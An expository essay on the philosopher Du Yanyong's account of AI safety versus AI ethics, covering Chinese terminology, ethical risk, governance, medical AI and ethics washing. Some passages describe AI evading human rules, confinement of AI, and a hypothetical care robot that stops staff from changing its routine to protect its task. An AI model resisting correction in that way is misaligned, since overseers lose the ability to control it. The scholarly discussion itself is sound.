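# Du Yanyong on how AI safety and AI ethics are related

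## Who is Du Yanyong, and what do the Chinese terms for AI safety and AI ethics mean?

Du Yanyong (杜严勇) is a Chinese philosopher of technology and a distinguished professor at the School of Humanities of Tongji University in Shanghai. Du writes about the ethics of robots and artificial intelligence (AI). AI safety (人工智能安全) is the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm. AI ethics (人工智能伦理) is the study of right and wrong in making and using AI systems, and the norms that come from that study. Writers in both Chinese and English disagree about whether safety and ethics are separate tasks or the same one, or whether one is part of the other.

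### From robots to governance

According to the author note to *The Ethical Washing in AI and Its Governance* (Yang and Du, 2025), Du was born in 1976, comes from Nanchong in Sichuan province, and works on the ethics of science and technology. Before joining Tongji University, Du was at the School of Marxism of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Most Chinese universities have such a school, and its name doesn't reliably indicate what a given member studies. It is unclear when Du moved. Du's articles have carried the Tongji address since at least 2024, but the author page of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* still gives the old affiliation, even though the newest paper it lists is from June 2026.

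Du's main texts, in order:

- Du (2016), *机器伦理刍议* ("Preliminary Remarks on Machine Ethics"). Machine ethics is the project of giving machines some capacity for moral judgement.
- Du (2017), *机器人伦理中的道德责任问题研究* ("On Moral Responsibility in Robot Ethics"). Public as an abstract.
- Wu Hong and Du (2021), an article on getting from principles of AI ethics to action.
- Du (2022), *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections*. Public as an abstract.
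- Du (2022), *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence Ethical Risk Prevention*, in English. The abstract is public and the full text is behind a login.
- Du (2024), *人工智能伦理审查* ("Ethics Review of Artificial Intelligence"). Public as an abstract.
- Du (2024), *人工智能"复活"逝者的伦理风险及其治理*, on using AI to "resurrect" the dead. Public as an abstract.
- Yang and Du (2025), on ethics washing. Open in full.
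- Lü Yujing and Du (2026), on paternalism in medical AI. Public as an abstract.

Articles on robot rights and military robots, a 2016 article on AI safety, and a 2020 book, *人工智能伦理引论* (roughly, "An Introduction to AI Ethics"), are also attributed to Du but are harder to document. The 2025 article is the strongest evidence of how Du uses words, since an abstract gives the conclusions and very little of the reasoning. Its drawback as evidence is that Du co-wrote it with Yang Jin, a doctoral student at the same school.

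Du's listed publications shift from robots towards institutions. In the 2017 article, Du argued that a robot cannot bear moral responsibility by itself, however autonomous it becomes, and that designers, manufacturers, users and government bodies must bear it. By 2024, Du was writing about how researchers, their peers and their institutions should review AI projects. The second position may have grown out of the first, since if a robot cannot be held responsible for harm, somebody has to set up the arrangements for holding people responsible. Neither abstract makes this connection.

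The grants behind the articles also widened in subject from robots to AI, and their stated aim became prevention. The 2017 article came out of a project on "problems of robot ethics" (机器人伦理问题研究). Both 2024 articles and the 2025 one acknowledge a major project of China's National Social Science Fund, dating from 2020, on "preventing the ethical risks of AI" (人工智能伦理风险防范研究). Du kept the older interests, though, as the 2022 article on sex robots shows.

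### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*ānquán*) normally covers both safety and security. In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and from a system's own faults, and security means protection from somebody who intends harm. For example, a car has a safety problem if its brakes fail and a security problem if a thief can unlock it by radio.

AI security, the protection of AI systems against attack, theft and misuse, therefore tends to have the same Chinese name as AI safety. An article with 人工智能安全 in its title may be about accidents, hacking, national security, or people losing control of very capable machines.

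Even a paper's published English title may not show whether 安全 means safety or security. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) wrote *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* for a Chinese engineering journal, which gave it the English title "Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly human abilities in all areas.) Most of what the abstract describes is what an English-speaking researcher would call AI safety, although the English title suggests a paper about hacking. The abstract traces the danger to models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. Its remedies include strictly limiting the values at the base of the system and giving the system human values. Another remedy, preventing 安全 problems that people cause, may well cover attacks.

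*人工智能的社会安全风险及其治理路径*, by Rong and Ren (2023), has an odder English title, "The Social Security Risks of Artificial Intelligence and Its Governance Strategies". The journal ran it in a section on disaster risk and public safety, so "social security" here presumably means public safety, not pensions.

Some Chinese authors who write in English do not choose between "safety" and "security". In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, a proposal for new university subjects, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026), who work in a school of safety engineering, treat "security and safety" as a single notion and shorten it to SS. They divide the field into the SS of AI systems themselves, the use of AI to improve SS elsewhere, and the new SS problems that AI creates. The second category includes software that spots people entering a dangerous area without a helmet, which is not AI safety in the usual English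 sense. Yet in the same passage, under the safety of industrial production, Wu and colleagues list a 2013 framework by Yampolskiy and Fox for keeping superintelligent systems from running out of control. Anyone who searches Chinese scholarship for "AI safety" will therefore find work on both workplace safety and superintelligence.

The word 安全 can also cover ethics, and it includes much of AI ethics in a scheme by Zhang and Li (2018), two authors at a law faculty. Their paper, *人工智能应用的安全风险及法律防控* ("Security Risks of AI Applications and Their Legal Control"), divides the risks to 安全 into three levels. The highest level is threats to humanity. The second is shocks to social order and to what they call "social-ethical 安全" (社会伦理安全), with emotional companion robots as an example. The third is dangers to an individual's life, data and privacy.

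In *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From Second-Order Control to Fourth-Order Avoidance"), Weng (2025), who studies national-security policy at the Central Party School, starts instead from the idea of an AI accident like Chernobyl. But Weng also lists "ethical debts" among the risks that AI could pass down to later generations.

Writing on AI ethics also covers safety problems. *我国人工智能伦理监管需求分析及对策研究* (2021), an article on the ethical supervision of AI in China, appeared in a research series on AI 安全, in the same journal issue as Liu and colleagues. Its signs of ethical risk include the misuse of personal data by internet platforms, job losses, and disputes over driverless car accidents, which are clearly a safety problem.

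These articles show that a Chinese author can put ethics under 安全, or accidents under ethics, without feeling a need to defend the choice. There are too few of them to show how common such usage is.

Du's own writing also uses 安全 in more than one sense. In the 2025 article, Yang and Du write that consumers care about a product's ethical standard because they want to protect their 安全 and privacy. Public authorities want "ethical 安全" (伦理安全) for the sake of social order, and anxiety about AI makes the public protective of its information 安全. A translator would probably use "safety" for the first of these and "security" for the last, and might hesitate over the middle one. The article's English abstract uses "safety-rights needs" for what consumers and authorities want. Du's choice of this word in any single sentence is therefore not enough to base a theory of AI safety on.

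### Where English-speaking philosophers put the boundary

English has the vocabulary to separate safety from security. It has no agreed boundary between safety and ethics.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard reference work, has an entry on the *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, whose current text dates from 2026. Its topics include privacy, manipulation, opacity, bias, relations between people and robots, and the moral status of machines. In the entry's sense, something is a problem for ethics only if the right course is unclear. Fraud does not qualify, because everybody knows it is wrong.

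That condition gives one workable way to tell the two fields apart. A driverless car clearly should not hit pedestrians, but building one that doesn't is difficult, and this is a safety problem. Whether the police should have the car's location records is an ethical problem, even if the car never crashes.

The entry describes technical AI safety as closely related to AI ethics but "not identical to it", and objects to framing AI ethics wholly in terms of risk. It argues that some moral considerations do not depend on consequences, and that where consequences matter, somebody must still judge which are bad. Some harms have already happened, so "risk" is the wrong word for them, and ethics should also cover what a good future with AI would look like. On this view, technical discussion of how to avoid a risk falls outside ethics.

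The line is less firm than that sounds. The same entry has a section on superintelligence and existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably final), which is also a central concern in AI safety. It counts Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the control problem, or how to keep powerful AI under human direction, among the discipline's first books.

From the other side, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025) define AI safety in their survey *Artificial Intelligence: Approaches to Safety* as an interdisciplinary field that aims to mitigate the harms AI systems cause. Taken literally, the definition is very wide: a biased lending program causes harm too. They then pick out four lines of research in which philosophers can be useful. Three of them have a technical ring:

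- scalable oversight, or supervising systems that have become far more capable than their designers;
- interpretability, or making the inner workings of a model comprehensible;
- corrigibility, or making sure that a powerful system will not resist when people shut it down or modify it.

They call the remaining one "ethical AI", which means instilling human goals, values and ethical principles in machines. They therefore count teaching a machine ethics as part of AI safety.

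A Chinese review, Xie, Chen and Yang's *如何认识人工智能的伦理冲突* ("How to Understand the Ethical Conflicts of AI", 2019), puts much the same work under AI ethics. It divides AI ethics research into the moral philosophy of AI, moral algorithms, the ethics of design, and social ethics. Moral algorithms are surely close to what D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini have in mind. The disagreement seems to me to be more about labels than substance, but it matters for reading Du, because a claim that safety "includes" ethics, or the reverse, may only reflect where an author puts this one shared topic.

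### Ethical risk and ethical governance

Du usually analyzes AI in terms of ethical risk (伦理风险), the possibility that AI harms people's rights, relations or values even when it works as designed. Yang and Du give the examples of invasions of privacy and dignity, bias and discrimination, and damage to social justice. A hiring program can rank applicants exactly as its makers intended and still treat some of them unfairly, so technical reliability (when a system does what it was designed to do without dangerous failure) does not protect against ethical risk.

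The phrase also puts ethics in the language of prevention, to which 安全 already belongs, so it is open to the Stanford entry's complaint about reducing ethics to risk. Du has at least a partial reply, since the 2022 abstract on risk prevention includes "ethical support" for the development of AI among its goals, which goes beyond listing things to avoid.

Du calls the response ethical governance (伦理治理), which means steering AI through norms, review, assessment and professional responsibility, as distinct from law. Yang and Du don't define the term, but their proposals show what they mean by it. They want public education in the ethics of technology, openness from companies about how they design and test their products, and ethical assessment and review of research. They also want "constructive technology assessment", which involves everyone with a stake in a technology in its development.

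Yang and Du also give law some role. Where profit conflicts with the public interest, they ask companies and regulators to work out detailed legal provisions for testing products against ethical standards and tracing failures. Their contrast between ethical governance and law is therefore one of emphasis.

Ethical design (伦理设计) means building moral constraints or values into a system during its development. Du names it in the 2022 abstract as one of the key tasks of risk prevention. Of Du's terms, it is the closest to D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini's "ethical AI", and so to AI safety as they define it.

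AI ethics also includes long-term control, meaning people's continued ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems as they grow more capable. Yang and Du discuss the "ethical red lines" that a European Commission expert group dropped from its 2019 guidelines on trustworthy AI. Two concerned lethal autonomous weapons and the social scoring of citizens, and the third would have ruled out, in principle, AI systems that people can neither understand nor control.

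## How does Du distinguish AI safety from AI ethics, and where do they overlap?

Du's most direct treatment of AI safety is 人工智能安全问题及其解决进路 ("AI Safety Problems and Approaches to Solving Them"), a six-page article in the philosophy journal 哲学动态 (2016, no. 9). The best public evidence of its argument is a two-sentence summary in Hou Naizhen's (侯乃禎) 2022 Japanese survey of AI ethics research in China, *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について*.

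According to Hou, Du wants to make AI safe by designing ethics into AI products, limiting where people use AI, and limiting how intelligent it becomes. Du's reason is that AI development brings various risks nobody can foresee. These risks exist even if AI never "surpasses humans" in the way the physicist Stephen Hawking described.

In this summary, safety is the goal and ethical design is one means to it. A moral constraint built into a robot would therefore belong to ethics because of its content and to safety because of its purpose. The same ordering appears in a report by a Chinese standards institute, which Hou also describes. One reason the institute gives for the strong emphasis on ethics in the government's 2017 AI plan is that ethical norms help keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

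Du's reason for taking safety seriously doesn't require a belief in superintelligence, so a reader who thinks Hawking's scenario is fantasy can still accept it. The same reason also applies to most new technologies, since they bring risks that nobody foresees, yet few people want to cap how good those technologies get. To justify a cap on intelligence, Du would need a further premise, such as that AI's surprises will be unusually large or hard to reverse, and Hou doesn't report one.

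The summary also leaves open what Du counts as a safety problem. "Unforeseeable risks" could mean accidents, attacks, social upheaval or all of these. Hawking is the only other person Hou mentions in connection with the article, so there is no evidence here that Du drew on the specialist AI safety literature.

Hou places Du's article among works on the dangers of a future AI that is a subject in its own right. These include Wang Tian'en (2020), who builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and treats AI as a threat to humanity's existence, and Zhao Tingyang (2018), who compares a super-AI to a god and proposes giving AI a self-destruct program. Du's stated reason is more modest than either of these positions, and this grouping makes the article look more concerned with superintelligence than the summary suggests.

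### What "ethical risk" adds

Du's vocabulary had changed by the English article of June 2022. In the abstract, Du calls the danger "ethical risk" and does not use the word "safety". Du wants research to clarify these risks, find "flexible and effective measures" against them, and give AI development ethical support. The priorities include broadening the theoretical foundation, evaluating ethical risks, and solving "core ethical risks". "Core" implies that some ethical risks matter more than others, but Du does not name them in the abstract or define ethical risk.

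Ethical design is the only measure that appears in both Hou's summary and the 2022 abstract. Its purpose was safety in 2016 and preventing ethical risk in 2022. This is the clearest textual sign that Du sees the two fields as overlapping, but it doesn't show whether "ethical risk" is a new name for the old safety problem, a wider category that includes it, or a different subject.

The phrase "ethical support" may help here. Chen Xiaoping, who heads the AI ethics committee of the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, used it in 2019. Hou reports that Chen described the basic mission of AI ethics as giving AI ethical support for the sake of human welfare. For Chen, this means both encouraging AI to do good and preventing it from doing harm.

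If Du means the same thing as Chen, which is a guess, then ethics, unlike safety, requires AI to help people. A robot that never hurt or helped anybody would be perfectly safe, but it would fail Chen's test.

The phrase also doesn't quite fit with the 2016 article. Chen thinks that slowing an industry down because it has problems only delays solving them. A limit on how intelligent AI may become is hard to describe as support for its development, unless Du thinks public trust depends on such limits.

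### One care robot, four kinds of problem

Du's scattered remarks are easier to compare under four headings: technical reliability, security, social risk and long-term control. The headings are not Du's, and neither is the example used here, a nursing home robot that lifts elderly patients out of bed and talks to them during the day.

If the robot misjudges a patient's weight and the patient falls, the problem is technical reliability. Preventing such falls is presumably safety work in Du's sense, although Hou's summary contains no example of a malfunction. Du's proposal to limit where people use AI would fit this case well, since the home could let the robot carry trays but not people.

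Du's ethics addresses who is responsible for the fall. On Du's 2017 account of responsibility, it cannot be the robot. The product testing and failure tracing that Yang and Du want the law to require would also apply here, although many engineers would regard both as ordinary quality control. Reliability therefore seems to be a matter of both safety and ethics for Du, with better evidence that it is a matter of ethics.

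**Security.** Somebody breaks into the robot's software, watches the patient through its camera and takes control of its arms. None of the proposals in Hou's summary deals with attackers, though a less capable robot would limit what an attacker could do. Du would consider the spying an ethical problem, since Yang and Du count invasions of privacy as an ethical risk, but it is unclear how Du would classify the break-in itself.

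Other Chinese authors classify such cases in different ways. Liu, Yang and Gao's 2021 article on the ethical supervision of AI lists the 安全 of data and algorithms among ethical issues. It also cites Wu and Du's point that an industry committed to "technology first" tends to overlook ethical risk. Wang Yanyu's *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI Risk", 2020) instead treats digital security as a category of AI risk, and Wang wants to separate AI risk from ethics. One of Wang's examples is DeepLocker, an IBM program that hides malicious code inside a neural network until the conditions for an attack are right.

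**Social risk.** The robot works as its makers intended and nobody hacks it, but it is such good company that the patient's children stop visiting. Du would almost certainly call this an ethical risk, and the evidence is firmest for this case. Du used that term in the title of the 2024 article on "resurrecting" the dead with AI, a practice that can disturb people's relationships even when the software works. Du's article on sex robots is about a similar worry.

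Xie and colleagues cite a 2015 work by Du, along with four other works, on how AI affects individual rights, regulation and society. In the same passage, they mention care robots as raising problems of personhood and dignity. The shared citation shows only the general subject of Du's work, but it is consistent with the same reading.

There is no evidence that Du also regards the loss of human company as a safety problem. Zhang and Li might, given their category of "social-ethical 安全". Du's "unforeseeable risks" might include it, but loneliness in a nursing home full of robots is fairly easy to foresee.

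Du appears to treat long-term control as a matter of both safety and ethics. In the robot example, the staff try to change the robot's routine, and it stops them because the change would interrupt its task. A limit on intelligence makes most sense as a safety measure if losing control is one of the dangers, and the reference to Hawking supports that reading. On the ethical side, one of the dropped European "red lines" that Yang and Du discuss concerned control.

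A machine can resist in this way without being superintelligent. Wang Yanyu gives the example of Gordon Briggs, who in 2015 programmed a robot to refuse human instructions when it recognized a threat to its own safety. Wang doubts that a machine will become conscious and set out to dominate people, but takes seriously the possibility that one could change its own goals, or form new ones, and then act on them. Like Du's 2016 argument, this makes control a problem even without the most dramatic scenario.

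In Chinese usage, "ethical risk" can extend to this case. An April 2025 report by the China Center for Information Industry Development (中国电子信息产业发展研究院) lists five ethical risks of AI: loss of control, infringement of rights, discrimination, social risk and problems of responsibility. But other people wrote that report, and they wrote it later, so it cannot establish what Du meant in 2022.

### Yampolskiy's separate science

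Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, separates AI safety from AI ethics more sharply than Du does. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, he and Fox complain that the boom in research on the ethics and safety of intelligent machines "has not brought real progress". They say that most papers only argue about which school of ethics, such as Kantian or utilitarian, to put into a machine, and that the field concentrates on machines no more intelligent than people.

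They think the usual ways of securing good behaviour break down beyond that level. A machine smarter than its makers can find a way around their rules. Correctly predicting what people would consider right does not show that it will act accordingly. Law and trade keep people cooperative because people can punish and help one another, but a machine more powerful than the state would have no reason to fear punishment and no need for help.

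They also do not expect such a machine to become moral by itself. A system that pursues a goal has a reason to protect that goal, because changing it would make achieving it less likely. They borrow an example about Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people because he does not want people to die. A machine with a harmful goal would likewise protect that goal.

Yampolskiy and Fox therefore want to supplement philosophy with an applied science called "AI Safety Engineering". For machines built from scratch, engineers would define goals that help humanity and make sure that the machine keeps them as it improves itself. Ideally, they would prove this mathematically. Yampolskiy and Fox do not want machines that deliberate about right and wrong and reach uncertain conclusions.

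They also discuss confining an AI and asking it only "safe questions", as a stopgap. For example, a scientist with two candidate cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask the AI which to try first. People devised both cures, so neither can be a trick by the AI, and the worst result of a bad answer is a three-year delay. The answer is also so short that it leaves almost no room for a hidden message.

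In the nursing home, a machine ethicist might ask how the robot should weigh a patient's wishes against a nurse's orders, while a safety engineer would ask whether the robot will still let the nurse switch it off after a year of learning.

Yampolskiy and Fox do not completely separate safety from ethics. They insist that a safe goal system has to reflect the whole range of human values, because a machine that maximizes just one of them could be disastrous. It might make people "happy" by running a current into their brains. Somebody has to work out what those values are, and Yampolskiy and Fox admit that philosophers have not explored this well enough. They also expect the experts who vet questions for a confined AI to know the latest work in machine ethics. Their proposal is thus closer to a division of labour than a complete separation. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini later put both kinds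 of work under AI safety.

Du and Yampolskiy agree that safety needs something from ethics, but Du trusts ethical design more. Du also wants to limit machine intelligence, which would prevent a superior machine from existing. This weakens the objection that such a machine will evade moral rules, though the objection applies fully if the limit fails.

Du also covers harms that Yampolskiy's scheme tends to miss. In slides for a 2023 webinar, Yampolskiy sorts the paths to dangerous AI into deliberate acts, poor design, effects of the system's surroundings, and runaway self-improvement. The hacked robot and the dropped patient fit easily, as does the robot that resists correction, whether because of a badly chosen goal or self-improvement. The patient whose children no longer visit is harder to place, because nobody meant any harm and the robot has no obvious defect. If this counted as poor design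 because the robot's makers gave it the wrong goal, so would almost any regrettable effect of a technology.

### Cases that Du's terms leave undecided

Wang Yanyu objects to the way Chinese researchers mix AI risk with ethics, arguing that the two differ in subject matter and in the rules they call for, and that combining them holds back the study of both. Wang counted more than 70 sets of ethical rules for AI, most of which had neither operational detail nor penalties. On this view, calling a danger "ethical" makes it sound like a matter of urging people to behave well. Wang is criticizing the Chinese literature in general, but the term "ethical risk" is a good example of the mixture.

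Wang's categories show how difficult it is to separate AI safety from AI ethics. Under "AI failure", Wang lists both a Tesla that did not recognize a white trailer in bright light and COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS was almost twice as likely to label Black Americans high-risk as it was to label white Americans high-risk. Yang and Du treat bias as an ethical risk. Both classifications are reasonable, since the program made wrong predictions and treated people unfairly.

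Du's texts offer two ways to distinguish safety from ethics, but neither settles whether a biased program is a safety problem or an ethical one. If ethical risk is the harm that remains when a system works as designed, the answer depends on what the program's designers intended, which seems like the wrong test. If safety is the goal and ethics a means to it, as in Hou's summary, there is no line between them. The reading that best fits the evidence is that Du uses "safety" for the aim of preventing harm, and "ethics" both for some of the tools for doing so and for the values that determine what counts as harm. Du doesn't state this in any of the documented texts.

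Even this reading gives no guidance when safety and ethics conflict. Suppose the care robot locks the door of a patient with dementia who would otherwise wander off and fall. The lock makes the patient safer but less free. It looks acceptable if ethics serves safety, but may not be if the loss of freedom is itself an ethical risk. Neither Hou's summary nor the 2022 abstract contains a rule for deciding which concern comes first.

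## Why does Du want both engineering and ethical governance?

A lock on a patient's door is a piece of engineering, but whether the staff may use it is a question of rules and judgement. Du's proposals nearly always deal with both, though no documented text by Du contains a complete argument for combining them. The following argument is a reconstruction:

1. AI brings risks that nobody can foresee, even if it never surpasses people. (Hou's summary of the 2016 article.)
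2. Engineers can reduce some of these risks by changing the machine. (Du recommends ethical design in 2016 and 2022, and again with Lü Yujing in 2026.)
3. Changing the machine is not enough. It cannot bear responsibility for what it does (2017), its maker may only pretend to have made it ethical (2025), and people may defer to it when they shouldn't (2026).
4. Changing institutions and people's roles is not enough either, because a doctor or patient can overrule a system only if its designers have made that possible. (2026.)
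5. Therefore AI needs both engineering and ethical governance.

The engineering half of Du's position is older than the institutional half. The three measures in Hou's summary of the 2016 article are ethical design, limits on AI's use and limits on its intelligence, all of which apply to the machine or to how people use it. Somebody would have to enforce the limits, so the article implies some kind of governance. But Hou mentions no duties for researchers, no safety assessment and no attempt to change public attitudes. In 2025, Yang and Du divide remedies into "internal" and "external" ones, but by "internal" they mean people's moral feelings, not the inside of a machine.

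Du (2022) sets four priority tasks in *An Analysis of Fundamental Issues in the Research of Artificial Intelligence*: a broader theoretical basis, the evaluation of ethical risks, ethical design, and a solution to the "core" ethical risks. Design is a job for engineers and theory is one for philosophers, while anyone from a company's own staff to a state body could do the evaluation. The tasks fit together if theory defines what counts as a risk, evaluation finds the risks in a particular system, and design removes the ones it can. The "core" risks might then be those that design alone can't remove. This is only one reading of the abstract, in which Du describes the research as "still at an initial stage" and doesn't explain how the tasks relate.

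### Two cases: medicine and sex robots

Du's fullest case for combining engineering and governance is about hospitals. *Ethical Dilemmas and Governance of Paternalism in Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Lv and Du, 2026; the journal romanizes Lü as "Lv") examines what happens when an AI system makes medical decisions with little or no input from doctors and patients. In traditional medical paternalism, the doctor decides what is best and the patient agrees. Now an AI system may rank the treatments and recommend one to both of them. Both keep the formal right to choose, but they may get used to accepting whatever the system ranks first.

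Lv and Du still think this kind of paternalism can help a doctor who faces an emergency or a rare disease, or a patient who cannot weigh the options, provided that the patient can refuse. This is the closest Du's work comes to a rule for the locked door. It doesn't settle the case, because a patient with dementia may be unable to make a considered refusal, and Lv and Du doubt that an algorithm can find out what the patient really wants.

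Some of their examples are plain technical failures. Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Lv and Du cite a study of nearly 28,000 patients in which it missed 67% of sepsis cases. They also describe a melanoma-diagnosis program that researchers in Heidelberg trained on more than 100,000 images of white people's skin, so it may do worse for everyone else.

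Other problems remain even if the program is accurate. A system may predict a patient's preferences better than a relative could, but Lv and Du argue that satisfying a predicted preference is not the same as doing the patient good. A patient who doesn't understand the recommendation cannot give informed consent to it. When a biased system harms somebody, it's hard to hold any one person responsible because so many people and components have contributed.

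Their remedies cover everybody involved:

- Patients should give explicit consent before anyone uses a decision aid on them, and should be free to opt out.
- Doctors should keep a limited authority, which means checking the system's advice and explaining it in ordinary language.
- Engineers should study patients' values at the start of design, build in a way to reject every recommendation, and keep testing and correcting the results for bias.

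Lv and Du want doctor and patient to decide together with the system's help, a relationship they call "medical democracy". They admit that medical democracy has no fixed procedure.

The engineering and institutional remedies depend on each other here. Patients can use a right to opt out only if the software provides a way to do so, and that option is of little use to patients who don't know about it. Lv and Du prefer TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, to the Epic program. TREWS doesn't interrupt staff with pop-ups or phone calls, and staff decide whether and how to respond to its alerts. This technical choice about notifications let doctors keep their authority.

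I find the case less convincing where doctors have to act as the safeguard. Lv and Du warn that clinicians suffer from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output without examining it, yet they rely on clinicians to catch the machine's mistakes. They respond that doctors should stay rational and learn more about AI, but they also think doctors have a duty to take account of a system that performs very well. They give no test for when a doctor should overrule one. The Epic program's missed cases are also more a reason for better engineering and outside checks than for a more democratic relationship.

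Du's shorter case is about sex robots. In the abstract of *The Ethical Debates About Sex Robots and Its Reflections* (Du, 2022), Du lists disputes over whether the robots objectify women, isolate their users or encourage them to deceive themselves, what consent and rape mean when one party is a machine, and whether people should campaign against the robots altogether. Du proposes building sex robots as artificial moral agents (machines that can take some account of moral considerations), drawing a "bottom line" for their development and use, improving the ethical norms, and setting up a comprehensive system of risk prevention. Du does not call for a ban in the abstract.

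Only the proposal for moral agents changes the robot itself. It might help with the dispute about consent if the robot could refuse a user, although the abstract contains no such example. It would do much less about isolation, or about how selling such robots affects the way men see women. Those problems depend on what companies may make and how people use it, which is presumably why Du also wants a bottom line. Du also suggests "positive sexuality", "positive psychology" and "positive technology" as foundations for research, so the broader theory Du asked for in the same year may have been meant to cover what benefits people as well as what harms them.

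Calling a robot a moral agent is compatible with Du's 2017 view that robots cannot bear moral responsibility if the robot merely follows moral constraints and people answer for the results. But somebody still has to choose the constraints. In *An Analysis of Ethical Tools of Artificial Intelligence*, Sun and Xia argue that tools for finding and reducing AI's ethical risks can become paternalistic, because they influence or replace human decisions. The same objection applies to a robot with built-in morals. Sun and Xia recommend shared decision-making modeled on medicine, and Lv and Du propose something close to this.

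### Why ethics and not only law

Du's reason for stressing ethical governance appears in an editor's note to a set of themed papers from January 2025. Du presumably wrote the note, which precedes Xia's *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) and names Du as the theme's organizer. According to the note, research on AI governance has two main directions, ethical and legal, and ethical governance will remain an important part of AI governance for a long time because it is more flexible and agile than legal governance.

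This is weaker than claiming that ethics should replace law. The note contains no example of the flexibility, but a hospital, for instance, can rewrite its guidelines in a few weeks, while a legislature may need years to amend a law. Quick revision matters more if Du is right that nobody can foresee AI's risks, since a law drafted today would probably miss some of them. Du had already asked for "flexible and effective measures" in 2022.

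However, a rule's flexibility also makes it easier to weaken. The note describes ethical governance as having "greater flexibility" (更强的灵活性). In the same journal issue, Yang and Du use the same Chinese phrase to explain why ethics washing, a company's insincere show of ethical commitment, is harder to pin down than false environmental claims.

Other Chinese authors had already lost some confidence in ethics without law. In 2021, Liu, Yang and Gao proposed combining ethical governance with law and policy to address its difficulties. Wang Yanyu had gone further in 2020, listing the failure of ethical constraints and corporate self-regulation among the reasons existing arrangements would struggle to contain future AI risks.

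### Ethics washing

Ethics washing, which Du helped to describe, is the main difficulty for Du's position. Yang and Du start from a definition by the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who modelled the idea on greenwashing. In ethics washing, a company responds to an ethical problem with a product by taking some action that doesn't solve it, then uses misleading information to make the action look like a solution. Yang and Du identify the practice by its hypocritical motive and false result. One of their examples is a company that promotes "AI for Good" while selling surveillance technology to governments and businesses.

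They think washing is easier in AI than in environmental matters because people broadly agree that protecting the environment is good, whereas AI ethics has many competing sets of principles. A company can pick whichever set suits what it already does, which Floridi calls "ethics shopping". Companies can also set up ethics committees whose procedures and results few outsiders hear about.

Yang and Du don't put all the blame on companies. They describe a kind of market with four groups in it:

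- Producers want to meet ethical standards but also to keep costs down. If nobody can show that ethical principles work, a convincing appearance is cheaper than a serious effort.
- Experts supply the principles. They do so partly because it is their job and partly for money and reputation, and technology companies influence their research.
- Consumers want protection for their safety and privacy.
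- Public managers want social order, and some of them may use their position for private gain.

Surprisingly, the public's wish for safety helps cause the washing. Consumers and managers fear AI and doubt that AI ethics works, so they demand stricter standards. Companies respond with something that calms people down. This works because the companies know far more about their products than anyone else does, and because checking their claims is expensive, even for a regulator.

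The evidence for this public anxiety is thin. Yang and Du say that consumers are especially concerned about information 安全, but the study they cite is, judging by its title, about people ignoring privacy policies. People can worry about their data and still not read those policies. However, in Du's own themed issue, Zhang, Zhou and Zheng's survey, *Analysis on Measurement of Value Sensitivity with Artificial Intelligence Among Public*, found that information 安全 did not attract wide concern. Transparency ranked first, followed by fair algorithms and job protection. Companies may therefore be responding more to a demand for fairness and openness than to fear for personal data. Yang and Du's mechanism would still work in much the same way, but "safety" would be the wrong word for the public concern behind it.

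Their external remedies aim to narrow the gaps in knowledge and cost through public education, ethical review and openness from companies, as far as trade secrets allow. Public bodies should also help consumers obtain evidence and defend their rights. The internal remedies concern moral feelings. Before anything goes wrong, schools and the media should give people realistic expectations of what AI ethics can achieve. After an exposure, victims should get psychological help and the authorities should try to rebuild public trust.

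These remedies only partly rescue ethical governance. Yang and Du regard the conflict between profit and the public interest as structural, so education and openness can limit it but not remove it. When they address that conflict directly, they rely on law, and suggest that third parties balance the interests involved in enforcing it. Ethical review has the same weakness as the company ethics committees they criticize, unless the reviewers are independent of the company. The exception for trade secrets also gives companies considerable room to hide problems. The result is a mixed system in which ethics can react quickly to new problems and law deals with people who have a reason to cheat. That is compatible with the editor's note and with Yang and Du's own conclusion that nobody should expect to solve ethics washing once and for all.

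Yang and Du also want ethicists to have more influence. Only 4 of the 52 experts who drafted the European guidelines on trustworthy AI were ethicists, and Yang and Du say those four had little influence. More ethicists might well have helped, but in the same article they list experts in ethics among the people whose motives contribute to washing.

The engineering half of Du's programme helps somewhat here, although Du doesn't make this point. An inspector can test whether a medical program lets patients reject its advice, which is much easier than testing whether a company is sincerely committed to patient autonomy.

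### Defects that ethics cannot remove

Xu Meng, a doctoral student at Wuhan University, attacks the idea that ethics can repair the technology at all. Xu (2026), in *Before Ethical Thoughts*, argues that ethicists start from the harm an algorithm causes and then demand a better algorithm, without first asking how machine learning works. Xu names three defects that are innate to it:

- **Data dependence.** A model is only as good as the data it learned from. If a company trains a self-driving car only on motorways, it will do badly in a city.
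- **Bias.** To sort anything into groups, an algorithm has to give some features more weight than others. Without assumptions of this kind it could not predict anything.
- **Opacity.** Even the developers of a large model may be unable to say why it produced a particular result, and publishing the source code may not help.

Xu calls these defects "pre-ethical" because they are neutral in themselves and become an ethical matter only when people use the system and somebody suffers. Xu therefore thinks it is unfair to demand that designers remove them, and that ethical measures can only soften the consequences. Of these measures, Xu prefers "envelopment", an idea from the philosopher Scott Robbins, which means restricting a system's surroundings, inputs and outputs so that its defects do less damage.

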